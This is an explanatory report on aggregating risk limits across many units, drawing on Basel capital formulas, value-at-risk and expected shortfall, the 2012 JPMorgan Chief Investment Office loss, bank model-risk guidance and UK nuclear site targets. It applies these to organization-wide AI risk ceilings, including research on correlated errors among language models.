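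The United States is further behind. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) recounts that regulators proposed their version in July 2023, met strong opposition and issued a second full proposal on March 19, 2026. The main part would apply to Category I and II firms, the largest and most international banks, and the trading rules would also apply to any other bank that trades enough (Debevoise, 2026). The proposal would end the use of banks' own models for credit risk and for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, errors and failed systems (RegAlert, *Regulatory Capital Rule*, 2026). Until a final rule takes effect, the largest US banks calculate risk-weighted assets with both standard weights and their own models, and must satisfy the stricter result.

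Both jurisdictions also have a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposure and ignores risk weights. US regulators loosened the US requirement for the largest banks in late 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Banking Agencies Finalize the eSLR Rule, With Some Adjustments* (2025) explains that the extra buffer for these banks' parent companies is now half of one version of the surcharge for systemically important banks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements*, required Tier 1 capital, a category slightly broader than common equity, would fall by 5.6% to 7.9% from its November 2025 level if regulators adopted all their recent proposals unchanged.

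### The charge for one loan

A bank that uses its own models for company loans estimates how likely each borrower is to default and how much of the loan it would then lose. It puts these estimates into a formula that the Basel Committee wrote. For a loan with one year to run, the capital charge per dollar is:

K = LGD × N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)] − LGD × PD

PD is the probability of default within a year, and LGD (loss given default) is the share of the loan that the bank would lose in a default. R measures how closely borrowers' finances follow the economy. N converts a value on the standard bell curve into the probability of a result below it, and G does the reverse.

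The bank does not choose R. For large companies, the rules set it between 12% and 24%, with lower values for riskier borrowers:

R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) ÷ (1 − e^(−50))

For a $1 million loan with a 1% chance of default and a 40% loss if it defaults, w is 0.393, so R is 19.3%. G(0.01) is −2.326 and G(0.999) is 3.090, so the value in the square brackets is −1.079, and N(−1.079) is 14.0%. This means 14% of such borrowers default in an economic year so bad that only one in 1,000 is worse, compared with 1% on average.

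The loss in that year would be 40% of 14.0%, or 5.6% of the loan. The formula then subtracts the average yearly loss of 0.4%, which the bank should already cover through provisions and interest. This leaves a charge of 5.2%, or about $52,100. Multiplying the charge by 12.5, the inverse of the 8% minimum, gives risk-weighted assets of about $651,000. Longer loans require more capital, and at two and a half years a further adjustment raises the charge to $65,600.

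The whole charge comes from the correlation, R. If R were zero, the default rate would be 1% even in the worst year, and there would be no charge. If R were 50%, the charge would more than triple to 16.4%, with no change in the borrower's chance of default.

### When separate charges can be added

The bank can calculate this charge without looking at its other loans. A thousand such loans need $52.1 million of capital, and the next one needs another $52,100. This is convenient for a limit on many projects, since each team can calculate its share of the total by itself. *A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules* (Gordy, 2002) proves that the calculation is correct only if a single common factor causes all the correlation between borrowers and no loan is more than a tiny share of the total.

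The reasoning starts with a borrower's financial health, which the model splits into two parts:

health = √R × economy + √(1 − R) × borrower's own luck

The borrower defaults if its health drops below G(PD). Once the state of the economy is known, the only remaining uncertainty is each borrower's luck, which is independent of other borrowers' luck. Across a very large number of small loans, good and bad luck cancel out, so the share that default is almost exactly the probability of default for that state of the economy. The bank's total loss then depends on the economy alone. Since a weaker economy increases the average loss on every loan, the bank's one-in-1,000-year loss is the sum of each loan's average loss in a one-in-1,000-year economy.

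The argument fails for a large loan because its luck does not cancel out. If the bank lends $1 billion to one company on the same terms as above, the formula still gives a charge of $52.1 million. But the company has a 1% chance of defaulting each year, which would cost the bank $400 million. The charge is meant to cover losses in all but one year in 1,000, yet it would fall far short in one year in 100.

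The formula can err in either direction when borrowers depend on more than one common factor. If half the borrowers depend on one economy and half on an unrelated one, the chance that both economies have a one-in-1,000 year together is one in a million, so the summed charges are too high. If all the borrowers are oil companies, a collapse in the oil price could cause far more defaults than the formula allows for, even in a good year for the economy. Gordy found a simple extra charge that corrects for large loans, but found no similarly simple correction for additional factors.

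A company whose AI products all run on one model may not meet the first condition, because its products are likely to share causes of failure besides the model, such as a filter or a supplier of tests. It would probably fail the second, because a few products account for most of its use.

### Two bonds that pass separately

Banks often limit trading with value-at-risk, an estimate of potential losses over a given period at a chosen confidence level. At 95% confidence, it is the smallest amount that losses have no more than a 5% chance of exceeding. Separate value-at-risk limits can together allow a level of total risk that nobody intended.

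Suppose two trading desks each buy a bond with a 4% chance of losing 100, and the bonds fail independently. Each desk has a 96% chance of losing nothing, so its value-at-risk at 95% confidence is zero. The chance that at least one bond fails is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, which is above 5%, so the two desks' combined value-at-risk is 100. A bank with 50 such desks would lose 200 on average and have a value-at-risk of 400, although each desk would still report zero.

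Value-at-risk can miss rare, large losses because it excludes any loss less likely than its cutoff. A system with a 0.5% yearly chance of killing a thousand people has a value-at-risk of zero deaths at 99% confidence. The figure would still be zero if the system could kill a million people instead.

Expected shortfall corrects this by averaging the losses over the worst 5% of outcomes. For one bond, those outcomes are a 4% chance of losing 100 and a 1% chance of losing nothing, so the average is 80. For the pair, they are a 0.16% chance of losing 200 and a 4.84% chance of losing 100, so the average is 103.2. The two bonds' separate figures add up to 160, which is more than the pair's 103.2.

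The expected shortfall of a bank's combined losses is never more than the sum of its desks' separate figures, however the losses are linked. If the desks stay within limits that add up to 160, the bank's total cannot exceed 160. The union bound gives the same kind of guarantee for probabilities. The final Basel standards for trading replace value-at-risk with expected shortfall, at 97.5% confidence. Expected shortfall is harder to estimate because it depends on the size of the rarest losses, for which banks have the least data.

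### Dividing the total among units

Limits that add up to more than the real total leave some of the bank's capacity unused. A bank can avoid this by charging each unit its average loss in the outcomes that make up the whole bank's worst 5%. These charges add up exactly to the total. Each bond in the pair above has a charge of 51.6.

The table applies the method to unequal bonds. Bond A loses 100 if it defaults, and bond B loses 50. Each has a 4% chance of defaulting, and the defaults are again independent.

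| Outcomes in the worst 5% | Probability | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both default | 0.16% | 100 | 50 |
| Only A defaults | 3.84% | 100 | 0 |
| Only B defaults (the part needed to reach 5%) | 1.00% | 0 | 50 |
| Average over the 5% | | 80 | 11.6 |

The bank's expected shortfall is 91.6, compared with 80 for A alone and 40 for B alone. B's charge is 11.6 because most of its losses occur in years that are less bad for the bank as a whole. If the bank sells A, B's charge rises to 40, although B has not changed. B's manager could therefore exceed a budget of 20 because of a decision on another desk.

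The bank can keep budgets stable by charging each unit its stand-alone figure, but the charges then add up to 120 and 28.4 of capacity goes unused. An AI company would likewise have to either recalculate every project's share whenever it launched or withdrew one, or keep budgets stable and turn down some projects that would have fit under the ceiling.

### The loss at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office

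JPMorgan had a bank-wide limit and allocated budgets in 2012, but its Chief Investment Office still lost at least $6.2 billion. The office invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. It also held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will default. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a detailed account in March 2013, two months after the bank's own report.

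In late 2011 JPMorgan told its Chief Investment Office to reduce risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold. Selling positions would have cost an estimated $500 million. The traders instead bought more derivatives that they expected to offset the old ones, and the portfolio's net size roughly tripled in three months, to $157 billion. In a later report, the bank traced the loss to this attempt to use less capital without giving up profit, according to *JP Morgan report confirms RWA reduction led to CIO loss*.

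The office had a value-at-risk limit of $95 million, measured over one day at 95% confidence, within a limit of $125 million for the whole bank. In January 2012, the office exceeded its limit for four days in a row and pushed the bank over its own. Top executives responded by temporarily raising the limits to $105 million and $140 million.

On January 30 the office adopted a new model that seemed to halve its value-at-risk immediately (Metrick, 2019, *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*). According to the Senate report, the figure fell from $132 million to $66 million. The positions were the same, but the office was now well below its limit and could buy more.

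The bank's report found serious faults in how the office had built the model. A trader had asked for the model, and its developer, who reported to that trader, had never built a value-at-risk model before. Reviewers approved it even though staff had to copy data by hand between spreadsheets that, according to the CFO, an internal group called "error prone". One spreadsheet divided a change in rates by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. Since the sum is twice the average, this made prices look about half as volatile as they were.

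Other measures showed the risk more clearly. By mid-April, the office had exceeded a limit on its sensitivity to credit prices by more than 1,000%. A measure of what the portfolio could lose in a very bad year reached $6.3 billion, close to the eventual loss, but a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's limits and warning levels between January and April. Traders also began valuing positions at more favorable prices than before, which hid some of the losses.

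In April the bank reported the office's first-quarter value-at-risk as $67 million. In May, after returning to the old model, it restated the figure as $129 million, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* (2012). In July, JPMorgan Chase acknowledged in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that the office's judgment, execution and escalation of problems had been poor, and that scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio's growing complexity. The bank later paid more than $1 billion in penalties.

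Even a correct value-at-risk would not have shown that JPMorgan could lose $6.2 billion, which was 48 times the restated figure. Value-at-risk covered a single day, but the losses built up over months in a portfolio too large to sell quickly.

### When a unit can change how its risk is measured

Under the old model, the office's measured risk was $132 million, 39% over its $95 million limit. Under the new model it was $66 million, so the office could increase its positions by 44% before reaching the limit again. By then, its risk under the old model would have been $190 million. Halving the measured risk had the same effect as doubling the limit, but it required only technical approval of the model, not an open request to the executives who controlled the bank-wide limit.

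The bank calculated its total risk from its units' figures, so the error also lowered the bank-wide number, and nobody looking only at the total could have seen that one part of it was wrong. A per-project tolerance can be manipulated in the same way. A ceiling adds a motive to underreport risk, because capacity is scarce and a unit that reports less risk can do more business. At JPMorgan, the pressure to save capital led both to the trades and to interest in a lower risk measurement.

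The bank's report attributed the new model's faults to mistakes and said the people involved had believed the old model overstated risk. Even if that is true, staff who need room under a limit have much more reason to look for errors that overstate their risk than for errors that understate it. Even honest corrections will therefore tend to lower the measured risk.

One remedy is to adjust the limit whenever the measurement changes. If a new model halves the measured risk of the same positions, the bank can halve the limit to $47.5 million, and anyone who wants a higher limit must ask for it. A second remedy, covered in the next section, is to have people outside the unit build and check the model.

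Regulators also use measures that a unit's model cannot affect. If a bank's own models put its risk-weighted assets at $400 billion and the standard weights put them at $800 billion, an output floor of 72.5% raises the figure the bank must use to $580 billion. The leverage ratio ignores risk altogether, which is why bankers dislike it. FindKnowDo's *Banking Agencies Ease Capital Requirements* quotes the head of a banking association welcoming the recent US change because the "risk-insensitive" ratio would no longer be the binding limit. A bank that faces only a leverage ratio has a reason to replace safe bonds with risky loans, since both use the same amount of capital. Such measures therefore work best as a backstop to a risk-based limit.

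Regulators can also raise a bank's capital charge when its trading losses exceed its forecasts too often. JPMorgan had its first such increase in three years after its losses exceeded forecasts for the sixth time in nine months, according to *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan’s market RWAs*. This rule penalizes banks whose models understate everyday losses, but it takes months to work.

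In 2012 the office already had several measurements that showed the danger, but no rule forced the bank to stop buying when they did, so more measurements alone would not have helped. AI companies are in a similar position when they design the tests, rate the results and can rewrite the thresholds. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research twice in 2026.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

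Banks have records of many thousands of defaults, so they can check whether about 1% of the borrowers they rate as having a 1% chance of default do default. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Five years without one would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above about 45%. It would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show with the same confidence, from experience alone, that the yearly chance is below 0.1%.

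Banks have a milder version of this problem, since nobody has observed 1,000 years of lending either. Their estimate for the one-in-1,000 year comes from the shape of the bell curve and a value of R that regulators chose, but they can extrapolate from data on ordinary years and past recessions.

Banking's closest equivalent to AI failures is operational risk, for which regulators abandoned banks' own models. The final Basel standards replace them with a charge that depends mainly on the size of the bank's business, at rates from 12% to 18%, adjusted for its losses over the previous ten years. An AI company could use a similarly crude charge, based on the number of queries or autonomous agents and increased after incidents like the 2026 break-ins. The total charge would rise as deployments multiplied, and a team could not easily lower it by changing a model. But it would do little to reward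 better safeguards, and a record of small incidents might be a poor guide to the chance of a catastrophe.

Banks can also add up losses from lending and trading more easily, because both are measured in money. To combine deaths, lost privacy and damage to elections, an AI company would need to decide how much of one harm equals another. It could avoid some of these comparisons by setting a separate ceiling for each kind of harm, such as a limit on expected deaths per year. Unlike a death from an AI-enabled attack, a trading loss is also mostly a transfer, since much of what JPMorgan lost went to the traders on the other side.

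The most important difference is that capital can protect a bank's depositors from its losses, but it cannot protect people from being killed with the help of an AI system. JPMorgan's owners absorbed the $6.2 billion loss, its depositors lost nothing, and the bank still made a record profit of $21.3 billion that year. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, the developer's shareholders might lose everything, but the victims would already be dead. A reserve can pay compensation only for harms that money can repair, and only up to its size. A $50 billion fund would cover 5% of the damage from a $1 trillion catastrophe.

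Bank regulation partly accounts for harm to others. When a very large bank fails, the damage to the economy can be many times the bank's capital. The Federal Reserve therefore set its capital surcharge for systemically important banks so that a bank whose failure would do more damage should be less likely to fail. The extra capital makes the wider damage less likely but does not pay for it. An AI limit could likewise require a lower probability for larger harms, without assuming that anyone could pay for them afterwards.

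### Liability insurance and reserves for AI developers

Supporters of AI liability similarly value insurance and reserves mainly because a developer that must pay for risk in advance has a reason to reduce it. In a 2024 article, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts hold developers strictly liable for harm from advanced AI, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Developers would have to carry insurance, with more coverage for systems with more dangerous capabilities. Because nobody could collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, Weil would add punitive damages in cases of smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

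Suppose a system has a 1% yearly chance of an accident costing $100 million and a 0.001% yearly chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 million a year from the accident and $10 million from the catastrophe. If courts award only the actual damage from the accident, the developer expects to pay $1 million a year. Adding $1 billion in punitive damages for the accident would raise this to $11 million, the total expected harm.

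The method makes the developer pay for a harm that it could never compensate, but a court must still estimate the chance of the catastrophe. If the court estimated it at 0.0001%, the right addition would be $100 million, and no record of past losses could show which figure was correct. The developer must also survive long enough to pay and have enough money or insurance to do so, which is one reason for requiring insurance or a reserve. Private insurance is becoming harder to find as insurers exclude AI from ordinary policies.

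The researcher Cristian Trout, also writing in 2024, proposed that the government insure the risks that private companies cannot cover. Developers would have to join and pay fees based on the risk they pose. The program would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers, instead of using loss data, and would score the answers in a way that rewards honesty. The fees would help pay for safety research, so they could reduce the risk even though they could not compensate for a catastrophe.

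A government fee of this kind could support an organization-wide ceiling if it covered everything a developer ran and rose with each addition. Developers know the most about their own systems, but when surveyed they would have the same motive as JPMorgan's traders to underestimate risk, because a lower estimate would reduce their fees. The scoring method may weaken that motive, but only if the reward for an honest answer is larger than the saving on fees.

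## Bank rules for managing many models at once

A large bank may use hundreds of statistical models to approve loans, detect fraud and set prices. Regulators use the term "model risk" for the danger that a model is wrong or that staff use it for a purpose it does not suit. Since 2011, US regulators have asked banks to assess this risk across all their models as well as for each one. UK regulators also ask each bank's board to limit the model risk it accepts, but neither country's guidance sets the acceptable level.

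### US guidance since 2011

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known as SR 11-7. The agencies asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers validate them, and consider how the models' risks combined. They also asked directors to make sure model risk stayed within the board's tolerance.

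The two agencies and a third regulator, the FDIC, replaced this guidance on April 17, 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents they withdrew, including a handbook for examiners. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the earlier text, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

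Under the new guidance, a bank ranks its models by materiality, which depends on each model's purpose and exposure (such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects). A simple model that helps price $50 billion of mortgages could therefore need more scrutiny than a complex one that predicts how many people will visit a branch. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to record it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it more important.

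This ranking saves work but can hide risks that many small models share. Suppose 100 models each affect $10 million of lending, and the bank considers each one immaterial. If they all use the same faulty property prices, the error affects $1 billion of lending. Under the guidance, banks should assess model risk in aggregate, including common data, assumptions and methods. But the guidance no longer mentions the bank's board, so it does not assign anyone in particular to compare the total with a limit.

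### The Bank of England's principles

The UK guidance, SS1/23, comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks allowed to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The table compares it with the new US guidance.

| | US guidance (2026) | UK guidance (SS1/23) |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Enough information to manage risk for each model and in total | One firm-wide list of models in use, in development or retired |
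| Ranking | By exposure and purpose | By materiality and complexity |
| Validation | Normally before first use, by people with enough independence to be objective | By people with no role in development and no stake in approval |
| Board | No stated role | Sets the model risk appetite and receives regular reports |
| Total model risk | Bank assesses it | Bank assesses it and keeps it within the board's appetite |

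The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) makes a named senior manager responsible for acting promptly when total model risk may soon exceed the board's risk appetite. This appetite is a form of organization-wide risk ceiling, but the board does not have to express it as one number. The appetite includes limits on how staff use models, thresholds for acceptable performance, and rules for exceptions.

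Some of these measures can allow more risk as the number of models grows. Suppose a board lets 5% of important models go past their validation date. That limit allows 10 overdue models if the bank has 200 important models, and 50 if it has 1,000. To prevent this increase, the board would need to limit the number of overdue models or, preferably, the amount of business that depends on them.

The UK rules changed only slightly in 2026. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *LIAF01/26* (2026), banks have a year to meet the SS1/23 expectations after they receive permission to use their own capital models. Banks that already have this permission must now also judge their stress-testing models against SS1/23.

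### Independent validation

Validation includes checking a model's design and data, then comparing its predictions with what happened. The US guidance calls for "effective challenge" from people who have enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. UK banks can achieve independence by giving validators a separate reporting line or by having someone else review their test results.

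JPMorgan's 2012 loss shows that formal review can fail to stop a faulty model. The bank's Chief Investment Office adopted its value-at-risk model, which reviewers had approved, nine months after SR 11-7 took effect. Better separation between the model's developer and the traders might have helped, but the reviewers also needed the skill to find the errors and the authority to stop the model's use.

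One of those errors was a single wrong division in a spreadsheet. The 2026 US guidance excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic from its definition of a model. A value-at-risk model would still count, but a bank that reads the exclusion too broadly might validate the model's theory without checking the spreadsheets that feed it. The UK guidance makes this less likely because it also calls for sound controls on calculations that do not qualify as models.

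### Generative AI and agents

The April guidance covers older kinds of machine learning, such as a model that scores payments for fraud, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of these systems "in the near future". They do not appear to have done so yet.

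On November 4, the OCC issued a separate framework (OCC, 2026) to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents, which it calls "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The framework suggests ranking each use by the consequences of failure, the authority the bank gives the system, and the degree of human oversight. A simple agent that can make payments could therefore rank above an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

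The OCC does not require banks to set a separate risk appetite for AI or to add up their AI risks. It reasons that AI changes existing risks, such as credit and operational risk, which banks already have to manage. A separate AI total could also count some losses twice, since a bad loan that an AI system approved is already a credit loss. Without a separate total, however, one faulty AI model could cause credit losses, discrimination claims and payment errors, and three departments might each treat their part as a small, unrelated problem.

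A bank could avoid double counting by keeping its existing risk categories and adding a list of the AI models that several departments share. The OCC's framework would support this. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may keep a complete inventory, consider how its systems depend on each other, and report concentrations to its managers. These steps are optional because the framework creates no new obligations.

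Examiners are nevertheless paying more attention to AI. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that routine examinations now include questions about AI governance, suppliers and ways to shut systems down. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes an AI examination guide, with its own risk tiers, for the state agencies that supervise about 79% of US banks.

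The UK has no comparable exclusion. *SS1/23* (2023), the Prudential Regulation Authority's summary of the principles, applies them to all models that inform business decisions, "regardless of technology". Its definition of a model also includes models whose outputs are not numbers, so it could cover a language model that sorts customer complaints. The US definition covers only models that produce quantitative estimates.

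### Why total model risk is seldom a single number

Banks can estimate the total effect of one shared fault more easily than they can estimate total model risk. Suppose an unemployment forecast feeds 60 of a bank's models. The bank can raise the forecast by two percentage points, rerun all 60, and see how much its expected losses change in dollars. It can repeat the exercise for other shared data and methods, but it can't add the results to get total model risk, because some mistakes overlap and others cancel out.

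The bank can test only the shared faults that its inventory helps it identify. The Prudential Regulation Authority wants the inventory to show direct dependencies, where one model uses another's output, and indirect ones, which might arise when two models use the same data. If each department keeps its own list, nobody may notice that a supplier's data feeds models in five departments.

Even a complete inventory cannot show how likely each model is to be wrong in a way nobody has noticed. Validators can estimate ordinary prediction errors from past results, but they normally correct design faults once they find them. Banks therefore report total model risk partly through indirect signs, such as overdue validations, exceptions and falling performance. UK boards also receive written judgments about the most significant risks. A board can learn from these reports that risk is growing, but not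 by how much.

### Risk tolerance in the NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for organizations of all kinds. NIST recommends that they determine and document their risk tolerances and keep an inventory of their AI systems. It does not prescribe a tolerance, because it holds that the acceptable level of risk depends on the organization and how it uses each system.

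NIST's framework lets each organization choose its own risk tolerance, so a hospital and a game studio can both use it. Two banks could also both follow it while one accepts a 1% yearly chance of a serious failure and the other accepts 0.001%. The Prudential Regulation Authority also leaves the level to each bank, but it requires the board to set that level and a senior manager to keep total model risk within it. An organization that follows NIST's framework could set a tolerance for each system without ever setting one for the total.

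### Evidence that language models share errors

Banks often try to reduce model risk by comparing one model with another, which works best if the two make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether large language models do, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

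| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both were wrong | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance would predict. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 resumes fit 30 jobs, and rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand. The models tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these differences was about 0.65, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

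Models from the same company shared more errors, but the effect was fairly small, adding 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. Switching to a rival's model may therefore remove only a small part of the shared error, especially if both models are among the best.

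These agreement rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not measure how often two models fail together. For one pair on Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer, such questions made up about 22% of the total, and the two models nearly always gave the same wrong answer. Any model may also be prone to certain wrong answers, and a mislabeled question would make two correct models appear to share an error. The models are now more than a year old. Newer ones are more accurate, which might make their remaining errors more alike, but these results cannot establish that.

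When one model checks another, the number of missed errors depends on how often both are wrong and how often their wrong answers match. Suppose two models each get 10% of four-choice questions wrong, and staff investigate only when the answers differ. If the errors are independent and the wrong answers random, both models are wrong on 1% of questions, and the check misses an error on 0.33%. If their answers match in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, it misses 0.6%. If the models also tend to get the same questions wrong, so that both are wrong on 5%, it misses 3%.

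Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and the overstatement was especially large for models from its own company. A bank that uses a language model as a validator should therefore test it against answers that people have checked, even if the validator comes from a different supplier than the model it validates.

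The researchers also simulated up to 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. If all 20 had used the same ranking, 75% would have received none. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Not all of this was due to shared mistakes, since good models should agree that some applicants are unsuitable.

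The ranking example is the closer comparison for a firm whose projects all use one supplier's model. That model will often make the same mistake on similar inputs, whichever department uses it. A second supplier could also protect the firm from an outage or a faulty update, though the study did not measure this benefit. The protection is weaker if both suppliers depend on the same cloud provider.

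### Three approvals and one shared model

Imagine a bank that approves three projects separately. The hiring team buys a tool that compares resumes with applicants' certificates. The fraud team uses a statistical model to block suspicious payments, with help from a language model that matches names to accounts. The customer service team runs an agent that checks customers' identities and can unblock their accounts. All three projects rely on the same supplier's language model, but only the purchasing department knows this.

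Each review looks reasonable on its own. The hiring team checks for discrimination, the fraud team tests how many legitimate payments its model blocks, and the customer service team measures how often its agent makes mistakes. The fraud team accepts some wrongly blocked accounts because customers can appeal to the customer service agent.

Suppose the fraud model wrongly blocks 20,000 customers a year, all of whom appeal, and the agent makes mistakes in 5% of the requests it handles. If the two systems' errors were independent, the agent would wrongly reject 1,000 of the appeals. But the language model has trouble with names that have several English spellings, which causes many of the wrongful blocks and also causes the agent to fail to recognize the same customers when they appeal. If the agent rejects half of the appeals, 10,000 customers stay locked out instead of 1,000.

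The agent's overall error rate would rise only from 5% to 5.45%, so it could still meet a limit of 6%. The fraud model's error rate would not change, because the extra harm occurs after it blocks the account. Neither team would see a breach of its own limit, so the bank would have to measure how many customers remained locked out after both systems had acted.

Staff might get an early warning if they noticed the hiring tool rejecting certificates with different spellings of the applicant's name. But the hiring team would have no reason to tell the fraud team unless it knew both used the same model. If the bank's inventory recorded the language model and version behind each project, staff could find the other two projects immediately. The bank could then have people handle appeals until it fixed the fault.

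## Nuclear sites with several reactors

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), limits accident risk for each facility and for the whole site. The main US goal for preventing reactor accidents applies to each reactor separately, so a site's total risk can grow with every reactor its owner adds. The 2011 accident at Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled several reactors, led researchers and regulators to focus more on the risk from whole sites.

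### How British inspectors judge a safety case

Running a nuclear reactor in Britain requires a licence, and every licence holder must produce a safety case, a practice AI developers have begun to adopt. Inspectors use the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), last revised in January 2020, to help assess these safety cases.

For a complex plant such as a reactor, the operator lists the faults that could start an accident and estimates how often each would occur. It then estimates the radiation dose people would receive and the chance that the safeguards would fail, including through common-cause failures and staff mistakes. Inspectors compare the results with ONR's numerical targets. EDF Energy, for example, adopted the targets as design objectives in its safety submission for the UK EPR reactor.

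Each target has two levels. The "basic safety level" is a limit that a new facility should at least meet. The "basic safety objective" is a much lower level of risk, at which inspectors need not press for further improvements. The table shows the accident targets, with doses in millisieverts (mSv). The legal dose limit for a member of the public from a site's normal operation is 1 mSv a year.

| Target | Applies to | What it covers | Yearly limit | Yearly objective |
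|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Whole site | Chance that an accident kills a given person on the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 7 | Whole site | Chance that an accident kills a given person off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 9 | Whole site | Accidents that eventually kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 6 | One facility | Any single accident that could give someone on the site more than 2,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
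| 8 | One facility | All accidents that could give someone off the site more than 1,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |

The two facility targets also have looser limits for smaller doses. Off the site, a facility's accidents may cause doses of 0.1 to 1 mSv up to once a year, and doses ten times larger must be ten times rarer. On the site, the limit for a single accident starts at 1 in 10 a year for doses of 2 to 20 mSv. The objective is always 100 times stricter than the limit.

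None of these accident limits is legally binding. An older plant can exceed a limit if its operator shows that it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk soon and has a plan to reduce it later. Otherwise, inspectors consider shutting the plant down.

### From one facility to the whole site

ONR notes that operators often give each facility a "risk quota", or allocated risk budget, and it wants their sum compared with the site target. According to the main text, a facility that just meets all its off-site limits gives someone nearby about a 1 in 100,000 chance of death each year. An annex to the same document puts the figure at 2 in 100,000. Five to ten such facilities would therefore reach the site limit of 1 in 10,000 if the same person were most at risk from all of them.

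For the worst accidents, the site limit can be stricter than the facility limit even if the site has only one facility. The facility limit permits accidents that cause doses above 1,000 mSv up to once in 10,000 years. If each of those accidents killed at least 100 people, a single facility at its limit would exceed the site limit for such accidents tenfold.

The target for these large accidents counts accidents rather than deaths. If three reactors had separate accidents that each killed 200 people, all three would count. If one earthquake caused all three, they could count as one event with 600 deaths. An accident therefore doesn't count for more when a shared cause makes it larger, although operators must consider the full effects when deciding which safety measures are worthwhile.

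ONR usually relies on the facility target because most safety cases hardly affect the site's overall risk. It expects operators to recalculate the site total only when the risk from one facility rises significantly or the site gains a major new risk. This saves work, but a long series of small increases might never lead to a new calculation.

The ceiling also applies to each site rather than to the whole company, so an operator with five sites could have five times the yearly chance of a large accident that it could have with one. A site limit makes sense for the risk to an individual, because someone who lives beside one plant faces little danger from another 300 kilometers away. It makes less sense for accidents that affect a whole country, and even less for AI systems, whose users and victims can be anywhere.

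### The duty to reduce risk below the limit

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires an operator to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, even after meeting the limit. ONR's guidance calls such duties goal-based, meaning they set a test of reasonableness and usually let the operator choose how to meet it. The operator can reject a safety measure only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and the higher the risk, the greater the disproportion must be.

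Suppose a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that would kill more than 100 people and cause £50 billion of harm. That chance is a tenth of the site limit for such accidents. A new valve would halve it for the reactor's remaining 40 years, preventing £1 million of expected harm. If a "grossly disproportionate" cost meant one more than three times the benefit, the operator would have to install the valve at any cost up to £3 million, even though the site is already well below its limit.

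Banks, unlike nuclear operators, can use spare room under a risk limit to take more risk. When a new model halved the measured risk of JPMorgan's trading office, the office could buy more derivatives. A nuclear operator cannot remove a safeguard just because a new estimate leaves more room under the limit. An AI project with a similar duty would have to add a cheap, effective filter even if it had used only half its risk budget. Without such a duty, every team could use its whole budget, and the company's total risk would tend to rise to the ceiling.

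The drawback is that nobody knows exactly when an operator has done enough. According to the UK government's *Ways of Working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable"), industry representatives said this uncertainty could lead to overly cautious decisions and demands for more evidence. A government taskforce recommended that ministers, not individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

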